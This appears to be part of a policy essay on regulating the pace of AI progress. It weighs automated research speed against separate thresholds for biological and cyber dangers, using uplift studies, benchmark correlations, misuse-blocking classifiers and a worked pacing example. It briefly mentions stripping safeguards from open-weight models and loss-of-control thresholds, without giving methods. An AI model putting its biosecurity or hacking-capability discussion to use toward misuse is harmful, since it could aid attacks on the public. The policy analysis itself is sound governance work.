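A high test score does not mean that a model can guide a beginner through real laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves a set of techniques that together model the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. Of the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

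So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI on completion runs from a 76% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 monitored steps. The pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold benefit on a typical task, though its interval also allowed for no benefit. The models tested were also about a year older than those of summer 2026.

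Novices improved much more on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. On the virology test, those with AI scored 27.7% and those without it 5.1%. The contrast suggests that a lack of hands-on skill still holds beginners back. AI might gradually help them overcome this, for example as models get better at interpreting photographs of failed experiments. That would greatly increase the danger, and it could happen without any change in the speed of AI research.

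Specialised models are a concern as well as general ones. Evo and Evo 2 are trained on genetic sequences and write DNA much as a chatbot writes sentences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that researchers used them to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen worked in laboratory tests and differed substantially from known sequences. However, Evo 2's successful designs stayed evolutionarily close to known viruses, and designing a phage is much easier than designing a human pathogen.

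Models that write DNA, such as Evo 2, owe little to automated AI research. Evo 2 came from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners, not from a frontier AI company, so a cap on research compute at OpenAI or Anthropic would not affect the next version. A general capability index would not reflect it either, because such an index relies on tests in subjects like mathematics and programming, which are not given to models that write DNA.

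### Open models and jobs

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that such models were making it pointless to restrict who could use Mythos. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats.

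IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months. If the same gap applies to hacking, a Chinese model could match Mythos Preview around December 2026. Chinese developers have often published their best models. A slowdown in American research would not withdraw models already published, but it could delay the next open models, since Chinese developers learn from American ones. It would also slow the fall in training costs, which helps dangerous abilities reach smaller groups. IFP estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year.

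Job loss is another danger that depends on how widely people use AI. Longport reports that Amodei has predicted AI could replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. This is still a forecast, and firms have been slow to adopt AI so far. But even if models stopped improving tomorrow and the measured speed of AI research fell to zero, employers could keep replacing people with existing models.

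### Does research ability predict dangerous ability?

If one underlying ability determined how well models did at everything, a regulator could measure how well they do AI research and infer their other abilities from that. Several studies have looked for such a common factor in benchmark scores.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model that is better at coding is therefore usually better at other things too.

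Other studies estimate how much of the variation in scores a single factor can explain:

| Study | Data | Share explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* | Benchmarks from its capability index | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 8 models from March 2023 to March 2024, 4 benchmarks | 92% |
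| Krakauer | 4 models from September 2024 onwards, same benchmarks | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that abilities became more specialised once companies began to build reasoning models, but four models are far too few to establish this. With only four, the first factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were completely unrelated.

These figures probably overstate how much one ability reveals about another, because most of them mix old and new models. New models are better than old ones at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two benchmarks will be correlated, just as children's shoe size and vocabulary are correlated only because both increase with age. None of these studies tests whether models' progress in hacking or biology speeds up in the same months as their progress in research, which is the useful question for pacing.

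Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on every kind of task, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because developers work on all of them at once. In its data, a smaller second factor distinguishes Anthropic's models, which were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents.

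The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight model that specialises in programming, the skill AI research uses most. The model roughly matched human experts on two tests of practical work with viruses. It scored no higher than other open-weight models, so the extra training in programming does not seem to have helped.

A model's ability to do AI research is probably a fair guide to its hacking ability, because both consist largely of reading, writing and running code. It is a weaker guide to ability in biology, and a regulator can learn almost nothing from it about specialised models like Evo. Even for hacking, it may indicate roughly how capable models are without showing when their abilities will next jump.

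### How faster research shortens the warning time

Supporters of the measure can accept all this and still argue that a speed-up in research would leave less time to prepare for every other danger. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* adds that the speed-up might come just as extremely dangerous abilities appear.

Suppose that a dangerous ability is 24 months away at the old pace, and that a defence against it takes 18 months to build. The table shows what happens if the field jumps ahead by seven months, as hacking did with Mythos Preview, and if faster research doubles the pace of progress:

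| Case | Danger arrives after | Defence is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 24 months | 6 months early |
| Jump of seven months in this field | 17 months | 1 month late |
| Progress twice as fast | 12 months | 6 months late |
| Both | 8.5 months | 9.5 months late |

In the second row, the defence comes too late even though research never accelerated, which is the objection to this measure. The reply is that doubling the speed of research, as in the third row, does more damage than the jump, and would do so in every field at once. Defenders who could handle one surprise might not manage several together.

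Lost time matters more in some fields than in others. IFP distinguishes dangers where defenders can get ahead from those where they probably cannot. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a new model to find and fix flaws before attackers get the model, as Anthropic's partners did. No comparable fix can quickly protect people from a new virus. If AI research accelerated, software defenders could use the better models too, but vaccine makers would still have to wait for trials and factories.

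This reply gives a good reason to watch automated research, but it doesn't show that watching research is enough.

### Separate limits for separate dangers

A regulator could also set a limit for each danger, and companies already have separate thresholds for some of them. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level in biology if it meaningfully helps novices create a known biological threat. It reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. Neither test includes the speed of research. The slowdown that followed OpenAI's Critical finding on hacking shows that a threshold for a single danger can affect the pace of AI progress.

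IFP gives examples of thresholds a government might choose, though it does not propose them as actual thresholds. For cybersecurity, the trigger could be an AI finding an efficient way to break a major form of encryption. For biology, it could be someone using an AI to make an effective weapon below a certain cost. Both seem too late to be the only triggers, because the ability would already exist by then. IFP also suggests that a threshold for loss of control could depend on a company's internal tests or on the harm from actual incidents.

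Anthropic applied a limit of this kind in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Johnson quotes Amodei's explanation for the pause, which was that the company's misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring.

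The release pause protects the public from misuse but lets the company continue its research. A cap on research compute does not stop customers from misusing the models already on sale. Because the two limits cover different risks, having one is not a good reason to go without the other.

Separate limits are most practical when a developer can hold back one ability without affecting others. IFP cites research in which developers removed a very small fraction of the training data and produced models that lacked strong abilities in a targeted field, such as dangerous virology, but were otherwise just as good. This would be harder with hacking, because a model that writes good software has most of the knowledge needed to attack it. And if a filtered model is open-weight, someone else can train it on the missing data.

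The common-factor evidence therefore points to a trade-off. If all abilities rise together, research ability is a better guide to danger, but holding back one dangerous ability means holding back useful ones too. Limiting dangerous abilities has less effect on useful ones if abilities are largely separate, but research ability is then a worse guide.

### What if the computing power goes to customers?

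Some pacing plans would move computing power from research to customers, which could make existing dangers worse. Companies already sell models that can help with hacking. Serving these models more widely or at lower prices may do more immediate harm than using the same chips for experiments.

In Larsen and Dean's example, customer work outside research rises from 19% of a company's computing power to 51%, which is 2.7 times as much. Suppose the company now receives 1,000 serious attempts at misuse a day and blocks 99% of them, so ten succeed. If attempts grow in proportion to this computing power, 27 of 2,700 will succeed each day. To keep the number at ten, the company would have to block 99.63%. In the example, the computing power for detecting misuse grows by about the same factor, which may be enough to check every request as carefully as before, but not to make the checks better.

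Attempts at misuse might not grow that quickly, because existing customers may simply use more AI and the people most determined to do harm may already have access. Defenders would also gain, since cheaper access lets more companies search their own software for flaws. The counter-reply is therefore more convincing for biology, where a few successful misuses could do great damage and defenders have no quick fix.

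IFP would also let companies put some of the resources into society's defences. A regulator could restrict which models the extra computing power may run. For example, it could require companies to serve the more dangerous models only to vetted defenders and use the rest of the capacity for models below the biology and hacking thresholds. Companies would then earn less from the chips they had taken out of research, so they would have more reason to resist the cap.

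### An example of a strictest-limit rule

A regulator could combine these approaches by setting a maximum pace for AI progress in each of research, hacking and biology, and slowing AI development until all three are within their limits. Overall progress could then go no faster than the most restrictive limit allows.

In the following hypothetical example, the research pace is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, and the hacking paces are AISI's estimates from February 2026 and November 2025. The biology figures and all the limits are invented. The example assumes that the regulator's lever slows every field by the same proportion.

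| Field | Present pace | Maximum pace | Share of present speed allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 2 times the old rate | 1.5 times the old rate | 75% |
| Hacking | Doubles every 4.7 months | Doubles every 8 months | 59% |
| Biology | 10 index points a year | 8 index points a year | 80% |

Hacking has the lowest share, so all AI progress must slow to 59% of its present speed. Research then runs at about 1.2 times its old rate, well under its own limit of 1.5, and biology gains about six points a year instead of ten. A regulator who watched only research would have slowed progress only to 75% of its present speed, and hacking ability would have kept doubling about every six months.

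Going at 59% of the present speed instead of 75% gives extra protection, but what is now a year's progress then takes about 20 months instead of 16. Work on medicine or energy is also delayed by those four months, although it poses none of the dangers that led to the slowdown. If the company could limit the AI's hacking ability separately, for instance by leaving attack exercises out of training, progress in everything else could continue at 75%.

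The outcome also depends heavily on the least certain measurement. AISI found that the newest models had outpaced its estimate that hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months. If it were really doubling every three months, the permitted speed would fall to 38%, and a year's progress would take 32 months. More measures also bring more false alarms. If each of the three had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 27%.

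Tests that have become too easy cause the opposite error, because models near the maximum score can't score much higher even if they improve. This partly happened with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, which hid a large gap in the ability to exploit flaws. No suitable unsaturated benchmark existed for finding flaws in source code. A regulator would have to keep replacing its tests for the rule to work.

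Even with perfect measurements, the rule would miss dangers from abilities that models already have. GPT-5.5 would still outscore the virologists if models stopped improving at biology today, so that danger requires controls on access as well as a limit on pace. The rule would also miss a small group training a genome model or a foreign developer publishing its own model's weights, unless it covered them too. It sets no limit for job loss, and employment statistics would show a problem only after people had lost their jobs.
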